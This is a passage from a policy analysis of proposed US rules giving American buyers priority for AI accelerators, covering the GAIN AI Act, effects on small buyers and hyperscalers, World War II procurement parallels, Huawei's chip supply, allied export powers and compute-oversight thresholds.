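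Individual suppliers can change these shares faster than a rule could. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching about 2 million H100-equivalents. The TPUs shipped that quarter had more computing power than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Google keeps many TPUs for its own data centers, and a rule that applies when a seller offers chips to foreigners would not affect those.

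Priority rules could also affect how much companies produce. The American Action Forum argues that chip designers need worldwide sales to pay for next-generation research, so export limits would eventually mean fewer or worse chips. This objection to a right of first refusal is weak while the shortage lasts, because Nvidia can find another buyer for nearly every chip that a foreign customer loses. The objection would be stronger against the GAIN AI Act's backlog test, which could leave finished chips unsold.

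## Would priority rules favor the largest buyers?

If a priority rule kept more chips in the United States, most of them would probably go to the largest cloud companies. Under the GAIN AI Act, any American could have asked for chips that a seller planned to export to China. But the seller would have chosen among the Americans who asked, and the bill barred officials from making that choice. Small firms and universities would have benefited from a slightly shorter wait. Their best hope of benefiting more would have been Nvidia's interest in not depending on a few giant customers.

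### How small buyers could gain

The bill's sponsors presented it as help for small buyers. The September 2025 amendment in the Congressional Record (2025) lists small businesses, startups and universities among the Americans it is meant to help. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren said that small firms would no longer have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants."

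The drafters did include one provision that small buyers need, which extends the right of first refusal to "a lesser quantity" as well as the full lot. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, a lot of 10,000 costs $250 million, which hardly any university could afford. A university might be able to buy 200 chips for $5 million.

The rule against giving foreigners better terms may do little for small American buyers, because it protects "United States persons" without saying which ones. Suppose a Chinese company and an American cloud company each pay $22,000 a chip for very large orders, and a university pays $30,000 a chip for a small one. The seller could argue that it complies because the American cloud company gets the same price as the Chinese company. Commerce would have to decide whether the university's higher price violates the rule.

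Supporters relied most on the long waits for chips. In *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and American Compass, a conservative think tank, argued that backlogs push smaller American buyers to the back of the queue. They cited a wait of roughly 12 months for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2024.

Keeping chips from China would not shorten a startup's wait by much. A rule covering only China would have given Americans at most about 5% more chips in 2026. With 5% more supply, a seller would clear a 12-month backlog in about 11.4 months, so a startup at the back of the line would get its chips two or three weeks sooner. Even this assumes the seller fills orders in sequence and no large customer gets in ahead.

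The backlog test might help small buyers more. Since even a late order for 50 chips would block an export license, a seller that wanted the license would have a reason to deliver the 50 quickly. It would have this reason only if it could clear its large late orders too. The seller could also refuse small orders that it might not fill on time.

### Why hyperscalers would probably gain more

Microsoft or Amazon could sign a purchase order for thousands of chips within the 15 business days the bill allows. A public university might first have to invite bids, and a startup might first have to find a lender. A cloud company could also file a request every time a seller posted a notice, while most universities would not have staff watching for notices.

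A small buyer might not learn much from the notice, because the bill does not require sellers to publish prices, contract terms or delivery schedules. A hyperscaler's purchasing staff already know roughly what an H200 costs and when it could arrive, but a university would have to spend some of its 15 days finding out.

Large cloud companies are also more likely to have a building with power ready, although Microsoft's 2025 complaint that it was short of both buildings and power suggests this advantage is not reliable.

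When Americans ask for more chips than a seller is offering, the bill does not specify which buyers get them. It only bars federal officials from acting to "allocate, prioritize, or otherwise select" one American buyer over another. Suppose a seller offers 10,000 chips, a hyperscaler asks for all of them, and 40 universities ask for 100 each. The seller could serve the universities and still have 6,000 chips for the hyperscaler. But it may prefer to sell everything to the hyperscaler, because that takes one contract instead of 41 and the hyperscaler will place another large order next quarter.

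A good reason for the ban is that it would stop an administration from using the act to favor one AI developer. But it would also stop anyone from using the act to favor small buyers.

The bill also exempts chips that a company designs and makes exclusively for its own use, which would include accelerators that a hyperscaler builds for its own data centers. The exemption has little direct effect, because the certificate matters only for exports to countries of concern, and American cloud companies are not putting many of their own chips there. However, hyperscalers' chips use the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia's. A hyperscaler could therefore still buy the memory that Nvidia needed to fill a startup's late order, even if that order stopped Nvidia from exporting to China.

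The hyperscalers' lobbying also suggests they expected to gain. Microsoft backed the bill, and Aigazine's *Amazon and Microsoft back new AI act targeting Nvidia's export power* reported that Amazon did too. This is only moderate evidence about the queue, because the exemption for trusted companies gave them another reason to support the bill.

Competition with Chinese cloud companies may have been a third reason. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* describes a clause in the September text that the later Senate draft dropped. Sellers would have had to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' home market. The clause would have benefited cloud companies but not universities.

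Small buyers can still benefit from chips that hyperscalers buy, because hyperscalers rent capacity to startups and universities, as the American Action Forum points out. A university that could not build a data center can rent eight H200s for a week. But in a shortage, the cloud company decides who gets to rent, and it also wants the same chips for its own AI products.

### Nvidia's hold over its customers

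Losing Chinese customers would not weaken Nvidia much during a shortage, and first refusal would let it choose which American customers get the chips that would have gone to China. American customers who were already afraid of offending Nvidia would have another reason to avoid doing so.

The backlog test could also change Nvidia's contracts. A firm delivery date would become a legal risk, since Nvidia could lose its export licenses if it missed the date. Nvidia might therefore ask customers to accept a wide range of dates, or to let it reschedule. A hyperscaler could refuse these terms, but a neocloud that needs Nvidia's credit guarantee probably couldn't.

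Nvidia has a commercial reason to favor smaller customers. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and rent them out, so selling them more chips strengthens two competitors. That is probably one reason Nvidia has spent so much financing neoclouds and AI labs. Nvidia might offer those companies the extra chips first, which would spread chips more widely, but only among companies Nvidia picked.

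The backlog test would favor sellers with the smallest American backlogs, which is odd because it would penalize a company when Americans want its chips more. If Nvidia had late American orders and AMD had none, AMD could certify that it had no backlog and apply to sell to China, while Nvidia could not. AMD would still have to pass the test on production capacity, which might be difficult because both companies rely on TSMC.

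Reason calls the bill a "government-imposed price control," which is an exaggeration. Nvidia could charge any price, as long as it did not offer foreign buyers better terms.

Competition authorities have looked at how Nvidia allocates its chips but have mostly said little in public. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, Nvidia disclosed that regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China had asked for information about its GPU sales and its efforts to allocate supply, though such requests are not accusations of wrongdoing.

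In 2020, China's antitrust regulator let Nvidia buy the networking company Mellanox on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying China on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated China's antimonopoly law. A U.S. law that made Nvidia serve American buyers first would be very hard to reconcile with the 2020 condition.

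US antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, although a dominant seller may break the law if it punishes buyers for also dealing with a rival. The GAIN AI Act would not have changed this, because it let sellers choose among American buyers. Nvidia therefore could not have cited the act to justify putting AMD's customers last.

### What the wartime contract figures measure

Critics of the American mobilization for the Second World War also complained that it favored the largest companies. Their main evidence was *Economic Concentration and World War II*, a January 1946 study by the Smaller War Plants Corporation, a federal agency that helped small manufacturers get war work.

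According to a study cited in *World War II prime defence contractors* (Kaen, 2011), 100 companies received about two-thirds of the $175 billion in prime contracts awarded from 1940 to 1944, and five companies received 20%. The study also found that the share of total manufacturing held by firms with fewer than 500 employees fell from 52% in 1939 to 32% in 1944, as reported in *American War Mobilization and the Use of Small Manufacturers, 1939-1943* (Heath, 1972).

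The contract figure overstates the large companies' share of the work in two ways. It leaves out contracts worth less than $50,000, according to a Time report on later Pentagon figures. It also counts the full value of each contract toward the company that signed it, even if subcontractors did much of the work.

Acquisition Talk's *Is small business hurt by industrial mobilization?* (2020) quotes a 1942 House hearing at which critics complained that 56 of the country's 184,230 manufacturing establishments held over 75% of Army and Navy contracts. Time reported in 1941 that six corporations held 31.3% of a year's contracts and 50 others held the next 43%. The 56 "establishments" were probably these 56 corporations. If so, the critics were comparing a count of companies, some with dozens of plants, to a count of individual plants.

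Even with these corrections, contracts were highly concentrated. But priority rules don't seem to have been the main cause, because the largest companies' share was just as high when rationing was weak or absent.

| Period | Top 100 companies' share of prime contracts | Contracts counted |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 1940 | 86.4% | Army and Navy contracts, over $11 billion in total |
| Second World War | 67.2% | $50,000 or more |
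| A Korean War year, probably fiscal 1951 | 61.5% | More than $10,000 |
| Fiscal 1958 | 74.2% | Military contracts |
| Fiscal 1960 | 73.4% | Military contracts of $10,000 or more |

Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020) quotes the 1940 figure from an official history. The figure predates the wartime allocation of metals by more than two years. The last two figures, from the Pentagon's *100 Companies and 118 Subsidiary Corporations*, date from peacetime.

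The official history attributes the preference for large companies to procurement officers' incentives. Investigators had sharply reminded the officers that they were personally responsible for their contracts, and one large company seemed more likely to deliver on time than many small ones. Large companies also had the factories. *The Arsenal of Democracy*, a study of where contracts went, finds that a state's industrial capacity in 1939 strongly predicted its share of the spending, while electoral politics mattered little.

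Priority rules probably made things worse for small manufacturers that had no war work. Ratings came with contracts, so a toy maker without a contract had no claim to scarce metal. Heath concludes that the Roosevelt administration gave most of the contracts and scarce materials to big business. The Smaller War Plants Corporation reported in its *Sixteenth Progress Report* (1945) that 530,000 small businesses had disappeared during the war. It did not say how many had closed for lack of materials, and many must have closed because their owners or workers had joined the armed forces.

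Economists still disagree about whether the war made American industry as a whole more concentrated. Heath lists several who think it did and two, Morris Adelman and Gardiner Means, who strongly disagreed. Reichardt (1975), in *Industrial Concentration and World War II*, found that concentration did not increase in the aircraft industry, one of the largest recipients of war money. Kaen compared the share prices of prime contractors with those of other companies in the same industries and found little sign of favoritism. But share prices measure how well investors did, so they are a poor test of whether small private firms could get steel.

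Procurement officers preferred a few large contractors because the officers would be blamed if a small one failed. Nvidia would have a similar reason to prefer large buyers if it had to choose among American ones. A hyperscaler is very likely to pay and to have somewhere to put the chips, and a startup may not be.

### Attempts to help small manufacturers

Congress created the Smaller War Plants Corporation in June 1942. *World War II and the “Crisis” of Small Business* reports that Senator Joseph O'Mahoney had warned that losing small business in the war effort would damage democracy. The agency could lend money, recommend small plants to the Army and Navy, and take contracts itself and divide them among small firms.

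The Small Business Administration helped small firms win 58,385 prime contracts worth $5.7 billion, about 3% of the $175 billion total, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Small Business Assistance Programs* (Chism, 1970). It rarely used its power to take contracts itself, placing only 12 subcontracts that way.

Results improved once the Army and Navy cooperated. After new agreements in April 1944, small plants' share of prime contracts rose from an average of 13% to 22% at the Army and from 8% to 24% at the Navy. By then, the war had less than 18 months left, and munitions output had passed its peak.

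The agency still struggled to get small plants into urgent programs. In November 1944, the Army needed more artillery shells, and the agency proposed 237 small plants within ten working days. Six days before the deadline, the Army decided which regions would make which parts, which ruled out some of the proposed plants. Only 26 of the 237 were due to get awards as of January 1945, and large plants got 75% of the program by value.

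During the Korean War, Congress tried again with the Small Defense Plants Administration, which helped small firms get 2,197 prime contracts worth $591 million in two years. The agency could only advise contracting officers, with one exception. If a small firm made the lowest bid, the agency could certify that the firm was able to do the work, and the contracting officer had to accept that judgment. It issued 125 of these certificates, which saved the government more than $5 million.

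Winning a contract could also be dangerous for a small firm. Novick and Springer observed in *Economics of Defense Procurement and Small Business* that when military spending fell, the cuts hit new suppliers hardest. Neoclouds that borrow heavily to buy accelerators face a similar risk if demand for computing power drops.

### Reserved shares, caps and public computing centers

A priority rule could be designed to spread chips more widely. Suppose a seller has 100,000 chips, American buyers want 150,000, and the seller serves its largest customers first. The table compares that outcome with two possible rules, one that reserves 10% of the chips for startups and universities and one that limits each buyer to 40%.

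| Buyer | Chips wanted | No rule | 10% reserved | 40% cap | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company A | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Cloud company B | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Neocloud | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Startups and universities | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The cap takes 40,000 chips from the largest buyer and splits them evenly between the second-largest buyer and the neocloud, so the smallest buyers get none of them. The reserved share helps startups and universities directly and takes only 10,000 chips from everyone else.

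The main drawback of reserving a share of chips for small buyers is that some chips could sit idle, because those buyers might not have the money for them. One percent of American companies' expected output for 2026 is about 69,000 B300s, which would cost roughly $2.8 billion at an assumed $40,000 each, excluding buildings and power. Universities could not buy that many without public money. Regulators could limit the waste by releasing any chips that nobody had ordered after, say, 30 days.

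Regulators would have to define a small buyer. The Pentagon's small-business programs relied largely on the number of employees, with limits that Chism puts at around 500 to 1,000. An AI startup with 300 employees and $5 billion in funding would qualify under those limits. The amount of computing power a buyer already owns or rents would be a better test. Regulators would also need to restrict resale, or small buyers could order chips and pass them on to larger ones.

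A version of the Korean War certificate could help universities. If an independent body confirmed that a university had the money, space and power for its chips, a seller could not reject the order as too risky.

Caps on chip purchases do the most harm when only the largest buyers have data centers with power ready. They would also hurt AI labs that own few chips, since limiting Microsoft's purchases would limit what OpenAI could rent from it. A cap on purchases would not cover chips that a company designs for itself, so Google could keep expanding with its own TPUs while Microsoft and Meta, which rely more on Nvidia, reach the limit.

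A government can also buy accelerators for public computing centers and share them among researchers. This makes better use of a small number of chips, because few research groups need hundreds of them all year. Taxpayers pay for it. In 2023, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for American researchers, and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Spent entirely on B300s at $40,000 each, that would buy 65,000, or less than 1% of one year's output.

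A public computing center would have to wait for its chips like any other customer unless it had a reserved share or a priority rating. If a government paid a hyperscaler to build and run the center, the contract would also need to specify who keeps the accelerators when it ends. By 1944, the 250 largest US corporations were operating $8.9 billion worth of usable factories that the government had paid for, and they held options to buy them, according to a 1946 report in Time.

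## Would foreign buyers and governments turn to other suppliers?

Chinese companies now buy a large share of their AI chips from Chinese makers, but American export bans and Beijing's policy explain most of that shift. Buyers elsewhere have no comparable alternative yet, because Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A priority rule covering only China would therefore drive away few customers. A rule covering every foreign buyer would be riskier, mainly because Taiwan and South Korea make the scarcest parts and could put their own buyers first.

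### Why critics expect buyers to leave

Critics of the GAIN AI Act argue that a buyer who could lose its chips to an American customer at any time will look for another seller. Brookings adds that the risk would outlast the notice period, since officials could decide in hindsight that the seller should have foreseen an American backlog. A cautious seller might leave the Chinese market to competitors, which would help an AI industry grow around non-American technology.

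In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell calls the long-run danger "designing out," in which China and other countries develop chips without American technology. American export rules cover many foreign products because they contain American technology, so the United States would lose leverage as well as sales. Howell also expects chipmakers to lose revenue, foreign capital and research partners. He quotes David Sacks, who called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei."

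Some of this argument is now out of date. Howell cited Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. A year later, Nvidia could not meet the demand its customers forecast, so losing Chinese orders cost it little. Licensed sales to China were only about 2% of its revenue in its latest quarter, and it raised its growth forecast in November even though it had just stopped those sales.

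Howell also compares the act to the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded before companies had to comply. That rule would have limited exports to most of the world. GAIN AI's later drafts covered only countries of concern, so they would not have put Saudi or Brazilian companies behind American buyers. The objection about driving the rest of the world toward Huawei therefore applies much better to the Diffusion Rule than to GAIN AI.

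### What happened to Nvidia's sales in China

Jensen Huang said in an interview quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share was about 40% in 2025, roughly the same as Huawei's.

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Four smaller Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, together had another 19% of the market. Few of Nvidia's accelerators can have been H200s, since H200 shipments were still trivial in mid-July. They were probably weaker models that Nvidia had sold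 to China earlier, or older stock.

Bernstein had forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% for the whole of 2026 and Huawei's would reach about 50%. IDC's figures suggest that Nvidia is losing share more slowly, unless Bernstein and IDC are counting different things.

A priority rule can't have caused most of this decline, because the first one took effect on January 15, 2026, after Nvidia had already lost more than half of its old share. The export bans came earlier. ABC News reports that Chinese chipmakers rushed to become self-sufficient after the US began cutting off Huawei in 2019, which supports Howell's argument about bans.

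But China already had reasons to build its own chips. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, five years before the Huawei restrictions. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, compares the policy to China's exclusion of Google in the 2010s, which helped Chinese internet companies grow. It argues that Beijing plans for the long term and knows it must secure its own computing supply.

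### Beijing's preference for Chinese sellers

The H200 licenses of 2026 were a useful test of the critics' argument because they gave Chinese companies more access to American chips. If unreliable American supply were the main reason these companies bought from Huawei, they should have returned to Nvidia. Many wanted to, but Beijing stopped them.

In July, the Chinese government prepared to let a few companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). Analysts described this as a temporary measure to ease a shortage of chips for training advanced models while Chinese chipmakers improved their own. Beijing kept most H200s out of the mainland to support those chipmakers, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's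 *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

China's policy therefore gives Chinese chipmakers the first claim on Chinese customers, which makes it a priority rule for sellers. An American right of first refusal would have made little difference to that policy. It might have strengthened the argument in Beijing that American supply is unreliable, but Chinese officials were already acting on that belief.

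A ban is also more likely than a priority rule to make Chinese buyers give up Nvidia's chips, because it removes a whole class of chips for as long as it lasts and companies have to redesign their software for something else. A right of first refusal removes only the chips that Americans want during a shortage. If Americans had turned down the H200s in Nvidia's stock, the Chinese buyers would still have received them. Buyers with intermittent supply are more likely to use other chips alongside Nvidia's than to switch completely.

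The worry that foreign buyers would switch permanently to other suppliers is a much better argument against the GAIN AI Act's backlog test than against first refusal, because the backlog test would have worked almost like a ban during the shortage.

A strict rule could also have reduced Washington's bargaining power in trade talks. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume Nvidia's sales to China so that Chinese shipments of essential materials would restart. Under a backlog test, the administration could not have offered chips in such a deal while any American order was late.

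### How much Huawei can supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than anything else. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in large quantities.
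- 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before US controls tightened in December 2024 or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

The stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be only 12% to 18% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

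The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. This is roughly true of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, where Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap at nearly 200-fold. Across all of Huawei's chips, the gap is about 25-fold, so a hundredfold increase would put Huawei well ahead of Nvidia's current output.

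Epoch AI's total is more than twice the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 390,000 H200-equivalents. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so on Epoch AI's total, the 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May would have roughly doubled, rather than tripled, what Huawei could add. A right of first refusal that stopped all of those chips would still have cut the combined supply from Huawei and the approved sales by about half.

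### What Chinese developers do with the chips they have

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since said that it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had passed half of the market by July, but that Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models in China.

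Huawei has to use more chips to make up for their weaker performance. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's flagship data center, in Inner Mongolia, runs about 113,000 Ascend chips. Together they provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It takes more than three of Huawei's 910Cs, its best chips of 2025, to match one Nvidia B300.

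Chinese companies are renting about 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign cloud capacity this year, and that could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*. This year's total is slightly more than everything Huawei will make in 2026. A Chinese company that lost its H200s to an American buyer might therefore rent Nvidia chips abroad before turning to Huawei, and Nvidia would keep the revenue.

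Lost sales could still matter if they lead to better software for Huawei's chips. Nvidia's programming tools are better than Huawei's partly because leading AI companies keep finding weaknesses, which Nvidia then fixes. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, since their shortage of chips gives them strong reasons to get more out of each one. That process has barely started, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. But it is the most plausible way for a temporary American rule to do permanent harm, because developers who had adapted their software to Huawei's chips would have less reason to return to Nvidia when the shortage ended.

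### What a buyer outside China could do

Suppose a German company has $40 million to spend, and a rule putting Americans ahead of all foreign buyers cuts its Nvidia order in half, as in the model's milder shortage. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. An exaflop in the table is a billion billion 4-bit operations a second.

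| Purchase | Cost | Chips | Computing speed (exaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Nvidia order | $40 million | 1,000 | 13.5 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia order cut in half | $20 million | 500 | 6.75 | 4,000 |
| Huawei order | $40 million | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 |

Half an Nvidia order would give the company about 70% more computing speed than the Huawei order, for half the money. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can generate text, so its chips could be a reasonable choice for running finished models. Some analysts told ABC News that Huawei's 950 series is roughly comparable to the H200, which may be fair for bandwidth, but Epoch AI puts the 950DT's arithmetic speed at about half of an H100's.

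The German company would also have trouble getting the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs this year, and demand in China already exceeds supply. A foreign buyer who left Nvidia's queue would probably have to wait behind Chinese companies for Huawei's chips. The Commerce Department has warned since May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips may violate American export rules.

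Buyers in the Gulf and elsewhere in Asia have mostly waited for American chips. In May 2025, the Saudi state-backed company Humain ordered 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and that November the US approved up to 35,000 each for Humain and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. South Korea's government and several of its largest companies agreed in October 2025 to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. In May 2025, a Malaysian official announced a national AI system built on Huawei chips, but the official's ministry withdrew the statement within a day. These decisions came before Huawei's newest chips went on sale, so they are weaker evidence of what buyers would do in 2027.

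Switching to AMD would not help a foreign buyer if the rule covered every American seller. A government could instead pay local companies to design accelerators, as South Korea and Japan already do on a small scale. This looks like the most realistic way for American allies to replace American chips, but the local companies would still need wafers from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and a competitive chip takes years to develop. Allies would have little reason to try it unless the rule covered all exports and lasted a long time.

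### Priority-rated orders in the European Union

The European Union has its own version of the Defense Production Act's ratings, but officials can use it only in a declared crisis. Under the EU Chips Act of 2023, supply disruptions must be causing significant shortages in the EU, and those shortages must prevent the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors, such as health or energy, badly enough to do serious harm. The Commission proposes the declaration, and the member governments decide on it.

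The Commission may then, as a last resort, order certain factories to make crisis-relevant products ahead of their other contracts, at a fair price. The duty covers factories that received a special status under the act or that accepted the duty in return for public money. A factory can ask to be excused if it lacks the capacity or the order would be an unreasonable economic burden. By contrast, the Pentagon can give its orders priority ratings in peacetime.

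On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a replacement law, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The draft keeps a two-part crisis test. Without a crisis, the Commission could not demand information, place priority-rated orders or organize common purchasing, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). An earlier draft called for companies to share information more proactively and for a more structured way to activate emergency measures, Euronews (2026) reported in May. The changes would therefore help officials act sooner but would not let them use priority orders in ordinary shortages.

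A shortage of accelerators for AI companies would probably not count as a crisis, but a shortage that stopped repairs to hospital or bank computers might. Even then, European factories could not fill the gap. The European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a briefing updated in October while the proposal was under negotiation, reports that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips and depends on foreign suppliers for the most advanced ones. A priority order could get chips for cars or power equipment, but not for training AI models.

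Europe has more leverage over chipmaking equipment, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU could require authorization to export them, as it did for vaccines in 2021. Withholding machines from TSMC would eventually reduce the supply of accelerators for European buyers too, so export controls would be more useful as a bargaining threat than as a way to get chips.

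### Whether Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could put their own buyers first

All three governments have legal powers to restrict exports, and all three have used them in the past:

- **Taiwan** can suspend exports of goods that are in serious shortage at home or abroad, under its Foreign Trade Act. It banned mask exports in January 2020. In September 2025, it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute, then suspended the plan within days.
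- **South Korea** can issue temporary orders on the production, distribution and export of scarce goods under its Price Stabilization Act. In February 2020, it limited mask exports to 10% of output.
- **Japan** can require government approval for exports under its foreign exchange and trade law. In July 2019, it began requiring individual licenses to send three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which alarmed Samsung and SK Hynix.

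Export limits on masks are much simpler than limits on wafers or memory, which companies sell under long contracts to a few large customers. But governments that limited wafers or memory would not need to ration chips among thousands of users. South Korea, for example, could require SK Hynix and Samsung to reserve some high-bandwidth memory for accelerators that Korean buyers had ordered, and let Nvidia buy the rest only if it delivered those accelerators.

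Such a rule would in practice take precedence over an American one, because memory and wafers are made before finished chips. In the model's milder shortage, Americans received 78 of every 100 units without a rule and 89 with priority over all foreign buyers. If Asian governments reserved 15 units for their own buyers, Americans would get at most 85. If they reserved 22, Americans would get 78, the same as without an American rule.

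Taiwan and South Korea probably could not use 22 units themselves, since they would need the buildings and electricity to run them. They also have strong reasons to avoid a dispute with the United States. American companies are their chipmakers' best customers, their factories depend on American chipmaking tools, and both countries rely on the United States for defense. The American memory maker Micron could also replace a little of the lost supply.

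Foreign buyers and governments would have a reason to respond if an American rule delayed orders such as South Korea's 260,000 chips. Korean memory would then be going to data centers in Virginia while Korean companies waited. Instead of changing suppliers, South Korea might only need to ask memory makers to fill Korean orders first. A rule that covered only China would not affect those orders, so it would give Taiwan, South Korea and Japan little reason to respond.

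## Would priority rules make oversight of compute easier or harder?

Officials would learn more from a priority rule about who buys AI chips, but almost nothing about what the buyers do with them. The GAIN AI Act would have made sellers keep track of late American orders, and the January 2026 rule makes them report how many chips they have shipped in the United States. Neither requires an American buyer to disclose what it trains. Officials could also end up knowing less about chips that a priority rule keeps in the United States, because the government's newest tracking tools cover only hardware abroad.

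### What oversight of compute involves

Visibility, allocation and enforcement, the three functions of compute governance, come down to four practical jobs:

- finding the large clusters and their owners
- finding out who uses each cluster, since the user is often not the owner
- learning what the users train or run on it
- stopping a use that breaks a rule

Finding large clusters is the easiest part of oversight. A cluster of 100,000 current accelerators draws well over 100 megawatts, so it is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. Identifying who is using the cluster requires the owner's cooperation or customer records. Determining what it is used for is much harder, because nothing visible from outside shows whether a cluster is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Stopping a training run depends on the other three tasks, since an agency can't stop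 a run it doesn't know about.

### Training-compute thresholds

Several laws treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough guide to its risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, in their frontier-model laws. A federal discussion draft released in June would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

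A large cluster can cross these thresholds quickly. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell-class chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 10²⁰ useful operations a second if training used 40% of that peak. It would reach the EU threshold in about 28 hours and the American one in less than 12 days.

Finding such a cluster therefore shows only that its users could train a model above the thresholds. To determine whether they did, regulators must rely on the developer's own count, which they have no independent way to check. Sastry and colleagues also warn that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires, and that some narrow models may be dangerous at low compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

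The federal government now judges models by their abilities instead. Under an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, agencies use classified benchmarks of a model's hacking skills to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model." Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order rules out using this framework to create mandatory licensing. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, but the administration had not published the framework or said which models it covers.

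This review starts with a finished model, so it does not depend on knowing where the chips are. It also comes too late to prevent a risky training run. Two proposals would go further:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the GAIN AI Act, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported.
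- A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a more direct tool. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies, by regulation or subpoena, to administer the act or to study whether industry can support the national defense. President Biden relied on this power in an October 2023 executive order on AI, which told companies to report two kinds of activity to the Commerce Department:

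- Developers had to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to say who held the finished model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how it had done in safety tests.
- Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast links between machines in one data center, had to report its location and total computing power.

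The 100,000-chip cluster has a peak of 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so its owner would have had to report it. With both kinds of report, officials could have matched large training runs to the clusters able to handle them.

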